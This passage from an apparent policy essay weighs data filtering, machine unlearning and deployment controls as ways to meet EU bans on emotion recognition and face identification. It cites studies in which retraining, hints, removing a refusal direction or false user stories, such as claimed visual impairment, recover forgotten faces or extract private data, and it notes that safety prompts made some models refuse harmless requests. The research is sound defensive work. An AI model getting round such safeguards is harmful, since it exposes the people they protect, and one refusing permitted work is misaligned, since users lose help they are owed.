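Safe-LLaVA also doesn't match the EU's bans very well. Of the five traits it covers, only race is on the Act's list for biometric categorisation, and Kim and colleagues didn't target religion, sexual orientation, emotions or names. In the LLaVA question-and-answer data, about 5,500 answers mentioned race and about 200,000 mentioned gender. A provider that cleaned the data only to comply with the law could therefore leave most of these mentions in.

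### The encoder has already seen the faces

Kim and colleagues could train their models on a handful of chips because they started with parts that were already trained. A model like LLaVA has an encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a language model, which turns those numbers into an answer. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) describes LLaVA's connection between the two as a few simple layers. The encoder in LLaVA-v1.5 comes from CLIP, which had finished training before anyone cleaned the LLaVA data.

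The encoder output that reaches Safe-LLaVA's language model therefore probably still contains information about race and gender, as the output of other general-purpose encoders does. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether it does. They found that the model mostly stopped mentioning these traits, but this is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability to infer them than it would be if the whole model had been trained on cleaned data. The cleaned data also include many refusals, so part of the method is ordinary refusal training.

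A provider that wanted to remove the ability itself would have to clean the encoder's training data too, and changing captions might not be enough, because an encoder can learn to tell faces apart without any words. *Unsafe2Safe* (2026) describes a method that instead edits the pictures to make people anonymous. The researchers discarded about 7% of 51,401 edited pictures because the edits had damaged the content. The loss is small, but a model trained only on altered faces might also describe real ones badly.

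### How much retraining filtered models withstand

Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to teach it what the filter removed. The best evidence on this concerns scientific knowledge, not faces. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models on text about the missing biology. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

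The computing needed to undo this safeguard is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for their largest model.

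O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data may be harder to get than the computing power. The dataset they used for retraining belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. Their argument is reasonable for weapons but less useful for faces, because the web is full of captioned photos of politicians. Researchers have also already retrained a small open model on a large collection of faces labelled with emotions, so an employer wouldn't need to pay experts to write training data.

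Developers can make retraining harder by training the model against the data they remove. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medical text, but every 50 training steps they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so the method may work even better on larger ones. Still, two million tokens is a small amount of text, about as much as 15 or 20 novels.

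The 0.10 million tokens in this experiment aren't comparable to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical writing, while *Deep Ignorance* tested models on specialised questions. A model can presumably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them.

### Why names are easier to filter than moods

Filtering toxic text out of the training data doesn't reliably stop a model from being toxic, and it can make the model easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

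A provider could make it harder for a model to learn whose face is whose by changing "Angela Merkel" to "a politician" in captions, and the model would lose little else. The most famous people would be the hardest to filter out. If the filter caught 90% of the captions, a president with 100,000 captioned photos would still have 10,000 in the data, while a local councillor with 20 would have two. CLIP's developers expected models to need fewer and fewer pictures per person, so the photos the filter misses will matter more over time.

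*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that partly compensates for such labeling mistakes. It directs what a model learns about a subject into a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can later remove. Examples that the labels had missed still mostly changed those parameters, and when some labels were wrong, the method removed the subject more thoroughly than filtering did.

Models learn about moods from many parts of their training data. Novels, letters, complaints, film stills and holiday photos all show how people look and talk when they are angry. If a provider deleted the word "angry" from every caption, the model would still learn about frowns from the pictures and about anger from the novels, and could connect the two. Removing the pictures and novels as well would leave a very poor assistant. There is even less to filter for social scoring, because it needs only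 ordinary reading and judgement.

Filtering training data probably suits the ban on sexual deepfakes better than any of the older bans. Explicit pictures are distinct enough for classifiers to find, and a generator trained on very few of them would presumably draw naked bodies badly. But if the generator's weights are open, somebody could retrain it on explicit pictures, which are as easy to find as captioned photos of politicians.

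### Supplying the missing facts

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if the user or a search tool provides it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions. Their filtered models lacked the facts but did well when the prompt included a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer.

The same applies to faces. Filtering names out of captions wouldn't stop an employer from giving the model labelled photos of its staff to compare with a picture. An agent could also search the web for the picture's caption and read the name there. To prevent this, the provider would have to restrict the search tool.

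This weakness can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to a database of the filtered knowledge. Similarly, a provider could let a blind user store labelled photos of her friends for use with a model that has not learned anyone's face. The model could then help her recognise those friends, but a stranger with a snapshot of someone could not use it to identify that person from its training alone.

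### Deciding before the training run

A provider has to choose which data to filter out before training, and the law may change afterwards. A provider whose model finished training in June 2026 could add refusals and output filters before the deepfake ban applied in December, but it would have had to retrain the model on filtered data to use this method.

Most companies bound by the bans can't filter training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that curating it takes large datasets, a lot of computing and access to the training process.

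Filtering also gives every customer the same model with the same fixed capabilities, which is why Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument". This is a serious objection for emotion recognition, because the same call centre is allowed to use the ability on its customers but not on its staff.

Two findings on model size favor filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found that the removed ability was also harder to restore in larger models. All of these models are small next to commercial assistants, so nobody can be sure that the trend continues. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, explains in Goldman (2025), *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that public research is rare because it is expensive. She says the large companies could easily filter their data but reveal very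 little about whether they do. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered the data for an open-weights model in 2025, reusing GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related material.

One of the strongest doubts comes from Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, the most encouraging study. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he worries that the study painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". He now stresses that filtering can prevent learning but isn't enough to protect a model whose weights anyone can download. He still wants researchers to put much more effort into training data, because he expects simple measures to add some safety when combined.

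His doubt matters less for a provider that keeps its weights private, since its users can't retrain the model without permission. It could filter names out of captions for its next training run and make its model much worse at recognising people from memory, however users phrased the question. But it would still need another way to deal with a recruiter who asks the model how a candidate felt.

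## Can the ability be removed after training?

Unlearning works on a finished model, so a provider can use it after a complaint or a change in the law, without the new training run that data filtering requires. The best current methods can stop a model from naming particular people with little loss of its other abilities. But in most tests, someone with a copy of the weights could restore the knowledge with a little retraining. Reading emotions is also much harder to separate from everything else a model does.

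### What it means for a model to forget

Exact unlearning produces the model the provider would have got by training from scratch without the unwanted data. Approximate unlearning only requires the model to behave much like that one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues explain that exact unlearning is impractical for large language models, so recent research aims at the approximate kind.

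A model can behave as if it had forgotten something and still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore propose a stricter definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a method has really removed the answer, nobody could work out from the weights which year is right. In symbols, with *θ* for the original weights, *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning and *Y* for the true answer,

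*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A model that has only learned to withhold the year fails this test.

### Forgetting one face

*PEBench* (2025) is a test built on invented people, including Ece Demir and Arthit Chaiyasit. Suppose a provider wants a model to forget Demir and remember Chaiyasit. It puts Demir's photos into a "forget set", together with questions such as "What is the name of the person in this photo?" and the correct answers. It puts the same kind of material about Chaiyasit into a "retain set".

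The oldest of the main methods is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. Instead of making the correct answer more likely, each step makes it less likely. Developers usually add a term for the retain set, so that training reduces

loss = average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the forget set − average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the retain set.

Here *x* is a photo with a question, *y* is the correct answer, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. The loss falls when "Ece Demir" becomes less likely for Demir's photo, and also when "Arthit Chaiyasit" becomes more likely for Chaiyasit's.

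The trouble is that the forget term has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own can quickly ruin a model, until it writes gibberish. In their alternative, the forget term is

(2/*β*) × average of log(1 + (*p*/*p₀*)^*β*),

where *p₀* is the probability that the original model gave to the answer and *β* is a setting. When *β* is close to zero, the method behaves like gradient ascent. At larger values, training stops pushing once the answer has become unlikely. The table shows this for Demir's photo, if the original model gave the right name a probability of 0.8 and *β* is 1.

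| Probability of "Ece Demir" | Forget term, gradient ascent | Forget term, negative preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.025 |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.00025 |

At a probability of 0.01, the model has forgotten the name for most practical purposes. Suppose that lowering the probability to 0.0001 would also damage what the model knows about Chaiyasit, reducing the probability of Chaiyasit's name from 0.8 to 0.2. That damage adds 1.39 to the retain term. Training with gradient ascent would still make the change, because the forget term falls by 4.6. With negative preference optimisation, the forget term falls by less than 0.03, which is too little to offset the damage.

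A third method scrambles the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers call it representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its forget term as

average over the forget set of Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* × *u*‖²,

where *h*(*t*) is the list of numbers for one piece of the input, *u* is a random direction and *c* sets how far to push. A retain term keeps the numbers for other inputs close to their original values. Demir's photo then produces something like noise halfway through the model, and the later stages have little to work with, while Chaiyasit's photo passes through almost as before.

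*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and used them to test an early version of this method. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on a general knowledge test.

None of these methods trains the model to answer "I don't know". In *PEBench*, a model that had been made to forget Demir called the person in the photo "Isabella Cruz", which counts as a success because the original name no longer appears. If the photo showed a real person, a confident wrong name could cause a new problem for somebody else.

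### How much models forget, and what else they lose

Most tests of removing knowledge from models that handle images use invented people, so that researchers can control exactly what the model has learned. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) used 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, each with more than 14 questions. Removal methods designed for text did better when models had to write an answer or fill in a blank, while methods designed for images did better on multiple-choice questions with pictures. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts about 20,700 questions in that test. It also describes a smaller test, CLEAR, with 200 invented people and about 7,700 questions, roughly half of them with images.

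*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FIUBench, which pairs 400 computer-generated faces with invented addresses, health records and criminal histories. The researchers trained a small model on 20 questions and answers about each face, then tried to make it forget 20 of the 400 people. The first row of the table shows the ideal result, a model that never learned about those 20 people.

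| | Quality of answers about the other 380 people | General picture tests (ideal = 100) | Details given about the 20 | Trace of the 20 in the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned about the 20 | 83.3 | 100 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0 | 60.8 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 37.1 | 79.5 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers | 56.7 | 93.3 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
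| Training to refuse | 33.6 | 90.6 | 6.9 | 64.2 |

The methods that removed the private information thoroughly also removed most of the model's information about everybody else. The model trained to refuse gave out the fewest private details, fewer even than the ideal model. But the last column shows the results of a membership inference attack, which uses the probabilities behind a model's answers to infer whether the material was in its training data. By that measure, the model trained to refuse retained more of the material than any other.

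Newer methods do much better. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods of making a small open model forget three of ten celebrities it already recognised. Plain gradient ascent made it forget all ten. HFRU, which changes only the part of the model that processes pictures, stopped it from naming the three in 99.7% of their photos. The model still named the other seven 99.1% of the time, and its general abilities didn't suffer. HFRU still needs an independent test on a larger group, because some of the same researchers developed it and they tried to remove only three celebrities.

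The results depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. After one variant of negative preference optimisation, the model failed to name the three celebrities in almost every photo. But when asked whether the photo showed a particular one of them, it still said yes about 85% of the time. A yes-or-no answer is enough for a user who already suspects who someone is.

In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for other ways to recover an identity that a model had been made to forget. They expanded the invented people from their earlier MultiPriv test into 60 profiles with 24 images each, trained six open models on them, and then used unlearning methods to make the models forget five of the people. After one of the better methods, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered only 14% of direct questions about the five, down from 99%,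 but it also lost more than a third of its answers about the people it was supposed to remember.

Reversing the question often still worked. This model would rarely give Demir's address, but might well name Demir if given the address. Sun and colleagues tested facts that the model had known in both directions before unlearning. Afterwards, it could give the fact when asked about the person 4% of the time, and name the person when given the fact 60% of the time.

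The 4-billion-parameter version forgot less. It could still work out 76% of the answers about the five people from clues such as their relationships to others, compared with 24% before it had learned any of the profiles. For the larger model, the figures were 33% and 29%, so most of its correct answers were probably guesses.

Sun and colleagues also report that unlearning can make a model better at confirming that two images belong to the same forgotten person. Their evidence for this is weaker, because every pair in that test matched, so a model could get a perfect score by always saying yes. After unlearning, the smallest model also confirmed far more pairs for the people it was meant to remember, which suggests that it had just become more likely to say yes.

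### What brings the knowledge back

Some methods fail against prompts alone. Lin and colleagues added hints to the question, such as describing the football manager Alex Ferguson as a veteran coach known for leading competitive teams. After scrambling, the model failed to name the three celebrities in 54% of their photos without hints, but in only 21% with them. HFRU withstood the hints. The weakest approach is to leave the weights alone and instruct the model to behave as if it had forgotten. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that a user can largely cancel such an instruction with another one, whereas training the same behaviour into the model made it stable against such counter-instructions.

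Fine-tuning is a bigger threat, even when nobody means any harm. According to *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biology papers recovered some of the content after fine-tuning on general-purpose text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that sentence structure matters more than topic, because examples about other people could restore a forgotten answer if they had the same structure. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred questions and answers about its own staff might therefore restore names that the provider had removed.

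*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that no unlearning method it tested withstood fine-tuning on related documents. A provider that runs the fine-tuning service itself can save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after each customer's fine-tuning. This takes little compute, and in the experiments it worked to some extent even on models that had been trained directly on the forbidden material.

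Nobody can remove an ability in a way that holds up once someone has downloaded the model and can retrain it. Deeb and Roger designed the standard test for this in 2024. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning when one treaty was signed doesn't reveal the date of another, so anything the model got right in the last fifth must have survived in the weights. Retraining on 628 facts recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method that left the model useful.

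Other work from that year reached a similar conclusion. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how Łucki and colleagues restored most of a scrambled model's hazardous knowledge by training it on ten unrelated examples. They also did it without training, by removing one direction from the model's internal state, much as other researchers have switched off refusals. They concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as safety training.

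The standard methods haven't become much harder to undo since. Xiao and colleagues used scrambling to lower a model's score on questions about cyberattacks from 57.6% to 28.7%, but retraining on other questions raised it back to 54.6%. Lin and colleagues tested faces by retraining their models on photos of the three celebrities the models had been made to forget. For one method, retraining on 1% of the photos, about a dozen, undid more than 80% of the forgetting. The most resistant method failed only after retraining on at least half the photos, which is still only several hundred pictures of very famous people.

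Researchers disagree about whether unrelated data can also restore a removed ability. It did for Łucki and colleagues, but Lin and colleagues found that up to 1,000 unrelated pictures damaged the model's other knowledge without restoring the forgotten faces. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) likewise reports full recovery from a small number of related samples and none from unrelated ones. The answer probably depends on the method and on how unrelated the data is. It matters little to someone who wants the model to name a celebrity again, since captioned photos of celebrities are easy to find.

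Apparent resistance to retraining can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little after retraining because unlearning had wrecked their general abilities. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning removes facts more permanently when models learned them in a separate round of fine-tuning rather than in their original training. FIUBench and Sun and colleagues' test both use fine-tuning to teach models about invented people, so removing knowledge of a real politician may be harder than those results imply.

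Filtering is harder to undo than scrambling. Rathi and Radford found that, in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, undoing the removal of whole documents took about 1.5 times as much retraining text as undoing scrambling, and undoing the removal of single tokens took 13 times as much. The gap was wider in larger models.

### Attempts to make the removal last

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why retraining works so quickly. A model's internal numbers vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the model along the few big ones, and those are also the ones that retraining restores fastest. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction is roughly

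1 − exp(−*k* × *σ*² × *T*),

where *σ* measures how much the numbers vary along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *k* is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along another with a tenth of the variation.

They therefore applied unlearning to the small directions. Combined with two other recent techniques, this lowered the cyberattack score from 57.6% to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. General knowledge hardly changed. The combination seems essential, because adding the new technique to ordinary scrambling lowered the post-retraining score by less than one percentage point.

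*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also reports encouraging results. After a model had forgotten five topics, the researchers retrained it on two of them for 1,000 steps, and it could then answer only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. But the test was small, and *BLADE* (2026) reports that both its new method and a strong competitor became less effective when researchers retrained the models on the forgotten material.

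Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically identical, so it appeared to have unlearned Korean completely. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A model that started with random weights and learned from the same English-only outputs then learned Korean about as slowly as one that had never seen it.

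Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it suggests a recipe. The provider first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model copies what the old one does and leaves behind most of what it merely hides. To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model partially instead of starting afresh:

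new starting weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + *α* × *β* × random noise.

Here *β* sets the size of the noise. When *α* is zero, the model doesn't change, and as *α* rises, less of the old model remains. More damage made the forgetting last longer, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60% to 80% as much computing, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

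That saves a lot of labels but only a modest amount of computing, so a provider is unlikely to do it for every complaint. But many companies already distil their big models into cheaper ones, and they could unlearn first at little extra cost. Most of the evidence comes from very small models and artificial tasks. On a more realistic model with 2 billion parameters, the method still slowed relearning but reduced general knowledge by almost five percentage points, perhaps because the researchers could use only a tiny amount of data for the repair.

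### Why a name is easier to forget than a mood

A request that a model forget Ece Demir is clear. The forget set is Demir's photos and details, the retain set is everyone else's, and the ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on Demir's data. Testers can tell whether the method worked, and the model loses nothing that other users need.

Ma and colleagues deliberately define unlearning for image models as forgetting facts connected with a picture, such as a name or a medical record, and exclude whatever anyone can see in it. They argue that hiding a face's features protects nobody, because the user is already looking at the face. They also expect that removing such visual attributes would seriously damage a model's ability to understand pictures.

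A model that can recognize a frown needs only a short further step to infer that someone is annoyed. To remove a model's ability to read emotions, a provider would have to decide what goes into the forget set. Photos with labels such as "angry" and "sad" would be an obvious start but, as with data filtering, they would cover only a small part of the data from which the model learned about anger.

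Another difficulty is choosing the retain set, the material used to preserve the model's other abilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* found that its method worked better when the retain set was very different from the text to be forgotten, because similar text taught the knowledge again. It could use general encyclopedia articles. A provider that wants its assistant to keep describing weddings, arguments and football matches would have to include pictures of them, and nearly all of these show people's feelings, so they could teach the model to recognize emotions again.

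In speech, similarly, a rising or flat tone helps a listener tell a question from a statement and a joke from an insult, as well as a calm speaker from an angry one. A model that ignored tone would be safer for employees but worse at following a conversation. The tests described here cover names and personal details, so they don't measure how much damage removing tone would do, but it would presumably do much more than removing a name.

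For some of the traits in the ban on biometric categorisation, removal might only partly work. A provider could try to weaken the link between a person's looks and words such as "gay", and few lawful users would miss it. But the model would still need the word itself and a general sense of how people dress and wear their hair, so a stereotype could survive in the stories it writes.

### Would it count as an adequate safeguard?

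Under recital 12 of the deepfake amendment, unlearning could count as a safeguard if it demonstrably prevents the model from generating the banned material or sufficiently reduces the likelihood that it will. The provider would have to remove the model's ability to generate realistic naked bodies. Removing information about the victims wouldn't help, because the user usually uploads the photo. The ability to generate naked bodies is a fairly well-defined target, but artists and doctors would lose a lawful use.

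On a hosted service, unlearning could be a reasonable part of the protection if it survived reworded requests, hints and repeated attempts. For open weights, whether it is enough depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which is unsettled. If retraining with a dozen pictures and a ready-made program doesn't count as one, most current methods would be inadequate on their own, and no provider could call relearning unforeseeable after several years of published research on it.

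For the older bans, the European Commission asks only for feasible and proportionate measures. Removing a general assistant's knowledge of emotions would fail that test on present evidence, since it would harm many lawful users to stop a few employers and teachers. Removing the link between faces and sexual orientation is easier to justify, but the Commission's guidelines don't require it.

Data protection law raises a separate question, because people can ask a company to erase their personal data. Sun and colleagues base their tests on the GDPR's right to erasure and broad definition of personal data. They argue that a model hasn't forgotten somebody if a user can still identify that person from what remains. This interpretation comes from computer scientists and doesn't bind courts, but it fits the purpose of the right better than checking whether the model still answers one direct question.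 A company that reports only that its model no longer gives a name hasn't shown that the data is gone, because a model that merely refuses to answer would produce the same result.

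## What can be controlled around the deployed system?

Suppose a recruiter sends a hosted assistant a picture from a video interview and asks how the candidate is feeling. Before the recruiter reads an answer, the provider can alter the picture, add its own instructions, steer the model's internal state and check the reply. It can also decide who gets an account and look for customers who break its terms. Most of these controls require no retraining, so a provider can change one soon after a complaint and apply it to only some customers.

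### Altering the picture

In 2023 OpenAI blurred faces in pictures from the Be My Eyes app before GPT-4 processed them. Users can't get around this by rewording a question, because the model never receives the face. Microsoft and Google had similar controls at the time, but The Decoder reported easy ways around both. Microsoft's Bing Chat told users that it would blur their picture "for privacy reasons", then advised them how to find the person through an image search or social media. Google's chatbot Bard deleted pictures of people, but Google's visual search tool, Lens, identified Sam Altman.

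Blurring also leaves many clues about a person spread across the picture, such as skin tone and body shape. In tests for *PrivMark*, blurring reduced mentions of age, race and similar traits by 55% in descriptions from the open model Qwen2.5-VL, and by 35% and less than 2% in those from two other open models. It also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on general questions about pictures from 63% to 38%.

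Blurring a candidate's face in a picture can hide a frown, but the AI Act also counts posture as biometric data, so a recruiter could still break the emotion ban by asking the model to infer emotion from the candidate's hunched posture and folded arms. For sound, the provider could give the model only a transcript. This would probably take the request outside the ban, but the transcript would still reveal most of the emotion.

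Crude masking can also make a model misunderstand the rest of a picture. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Without Exposing*, therefore replace the sensitive part with a plausible substitute, such as a different name on a letter. An image generator adds noise to the picture and rebuilds it in small steps, each of which moves it in the direction

*v* + *η* × *u*.

Here *v* leads towards the substitute, *u* leads back to the original, and *η* sets the weight given to the original. Outside the sensitive region, *η* is 1. Inside it, *η* is smaller during the early steps, which keeps the rough layout, and then zero, which lets the details change.

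The researchers scored each method by 2*PF*/(*P* + *F*), where *P* measures how well the method hides the sensitive content and *F* measures how natural and usable the picture remains. A black bar that hides everything (*P* = 1) but ruins the picture (*F* = 0.2) would score 0.33. On pictures containing text, such as names and addresses, the new method beat the best alternative by 10.4%.

The method still needs somebody to mark what is sensitive, and the details it substitutes are false. It can change a person's apparent age, ethnicity or gender, which works well for protecting a stranger in the background of a holiday photo. But a blind user who asked about the person in front of her would get a confident description of somebody who doesn't exist.

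### Standing instructions

A standing instruction such as "do not judge the emotions of job candidates" costs almost nothing, and the wording can differ for each product.

In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such an instruction protects personal data. They made 500 pictures of sticky notes with invented passwords, phone numbers and other private details. A user claimed to have written the note, said the handwriting was illegible and asked the model to read it. The researchers also tried 25 real pictures, including emails, forms and identity cards. The table shows how often each model disclosed the data in full.

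| Model | Sticky notes, no instruction | Sticky notes, with instruction | Real pictures, no instruction | Real pictures, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

The instruction had no effect on Gemini with the sticky notes, although it worked with the real pictures and with the same kind of data supplied as plain text. A provider that had tested it only on text would have missed this failure. There were also so few real pictures that, despite the zeros, the true rate for them could be as high as about 14%.

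Changing the user's story had a large effect even without the instruction. In a smaller sample, Claude disclosed the data 86.5% of the time when the user claimed to have written the note, but 38.5% when the user claimed to own the data and need it "for compliance purposes". GPT-5.2's rate rose from 36.5% to 72.9% when the user claimed to have a visual impairment. Only Grok-4 had the same rate, 18.8%, for every story. The models couldn't check any of these claims, nor could they check a recruiter's claim to be asking about a friend.

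These tests used writing in pictures rather than faces, so they show how unreliable instructions can be but don't measure how often an instruction would stop a model from judging a candidate's mood. *Defeating Cerberus* (Zhang, Akkus and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences between small open models. A safety message in the standing instructions made two of them refuse every request, including harmless ones, while a third ignored the message completely when asked to read private details from tables.

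### Steering the model

A provider can also intervene in the model's internal state, using the kind of direction that other researchers removed to switch off refusals. Zhang and colleagues gave the models 2,000 example sentences, with and without private information, and calculated the main direction *v* in which the internal states differed. They then added it to some of the weights:

new weights = old weights + *c* × *v*.

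The setting *c* controls how strong the effect is. If *c* is too low, the model still reads out private data, and if it is too high, the model refuses harmless requests or writes nonsense. For one model, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 avoided both problems.

The edited models refused 93.3% of requests for private data on average, with results from 84.5% to 100% across three models and two sets of pictures. Nonsense answers counted as refusals. The models refused at most 1.3% of one set of harmless requests and 6.5% of another. Some failures are particularly relevant to the EU's bans. Instead of reading the address on an identity card, a model sometimes guessed where the person lived from their face and name. The edit had taught it to withhold private text, but not to avoid inferences from someone's appearance.

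Zhang and colleagues changed the model's weights once, which affected every user. Steering at run time adds the direction to the model's internal state during each request, so a provider could turn steering on for a recruitment firm and leave it off for a blind user's app.

*PrivMark* tests run-time steering on questions about age, race, eye colour, gender and weight. Steering with one direction raised the refusal rate from 3% to 70% in one open model, from 9% to 79% in another and from 54% to 94% in a third. A second direction made the models mention these traits less often in ordinary descriptions. But applying both at once to the first two models raised refusals to only 20% and 34% and cut scores on general questions by more than half, apparently because the directions interfered with each other. A provider that added separate directions for emotions, race and names could have the same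 problem.

### Checking the reply

An output classifier is a program that checks the finished reply and decides whether the user may see it. It works regardless of how the user worded the request, and it can catch information that nobody asked for. Wang and colleagues recommend filtering replies for personal data as well as using standing instructions.

The order of the checks matters. In the main test, Claude disclosed the data in 372 replies and then added a privacy warning in 331 of them, so a filter that treated cautious language as a sign of safety would have let most of these replies through. The provider must also hold back each reply until the checks finish, because a warning or a block is little use once the user has read the data.

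A judgement about someone's mood is harder for a filter to detect than a credit card number, which has a fixed format, or nudity in a generated picture, which a classifier can learn to spot. "She kept looking away and her answers got shorter" contains no emotion word, but a recruiter will understand what it implies about her mood. A filter strict enough to block that sentence would also block many ordinary descriptions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sensibly warns that a blocked output doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

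### Removing or withholding a feature

Microsoft's Face API, a service that other companies' software can call to analyse faces, used to guess people's emotions. In June 2022, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that new customers would no longer get this feature and existing ones had a year to stop using it. Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotions, and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across situations and regions. It also withdrew guesses about gender and age. Customers who wanted to recognise faces had to apply and explain how they would use the service.

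Microsoft kept the withdrawn abilities for apps that help disabled people, such as its own Seeing AI. Limiting access by app separates blind users from recruiters far better than a trained refusal can, because Microsoft controls the app and knows its purpose. But Microsoft could do this only because emotion detection was a separate function, which it could switch off while still letting customers detect faces, glasses and head position. A general assistant has no such function to remove. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, and for those it instead told customers, in an earlier version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, not to infer emotional states from facial expressions or speech patterns.

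Restricting or withdrawing a purpose-built feature can have little effect if customers can get the same answer from a general assistant, as Google's history with celebrity recognition shows. Google Cloud offered a tool for naming celebrities only to established media and entertainment companies and their partners, after a manual review, and only for professionally made video. In September 2025, it shut down celebrity recognition in its Vision API. Yet Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later general-purpose model from Google, recognised about two thirds of the pictures of people in *Mandela-Bench*.

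Meta removed a feature built for face recognition before anyone could use it. Dellinger (2026), in *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*, reports that Wired found inactive code called NameTag on 4 June 2026 in the Meta AI app, which people had downloaded onto more than 50 million devices. The code was reportedly meant to identify people whom wearers of Meta's smart glasses looked at. Meta removed it the next day, and its spokesman complained that Wired had taken too long to mention that the feature wasn't enabled.

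Meta removed NameTag quickly because it was separate from the rest of the app, and outsiders could find it because the code was on people's phones. They would have had much more trouble finding a similar ability in a model on Meta's servers. Meta didn't promise to abandon the idea, and its spokesman told Wired that the company had made no final decision.

### What the terms forbid

A provider that can't remove an ability from its model can still forbid certain uses in its terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules closely resemble the EU's bans, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is more general.

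| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions | Forbidden at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Forbidden in any setting, except for medical or safety reasons | No specific rule |
| Social scoring | Forbidden, along with other classification of people by behaviour, traits or biometric data | Forbidden to score trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | No specific rule |
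| Biometric identification | Forbidden live in public places; no facial recognition databases without consent | Forbidden to use facial recognition to track people without consent | Forbidden to use biometrics without legally required consent, or to track people without consent |

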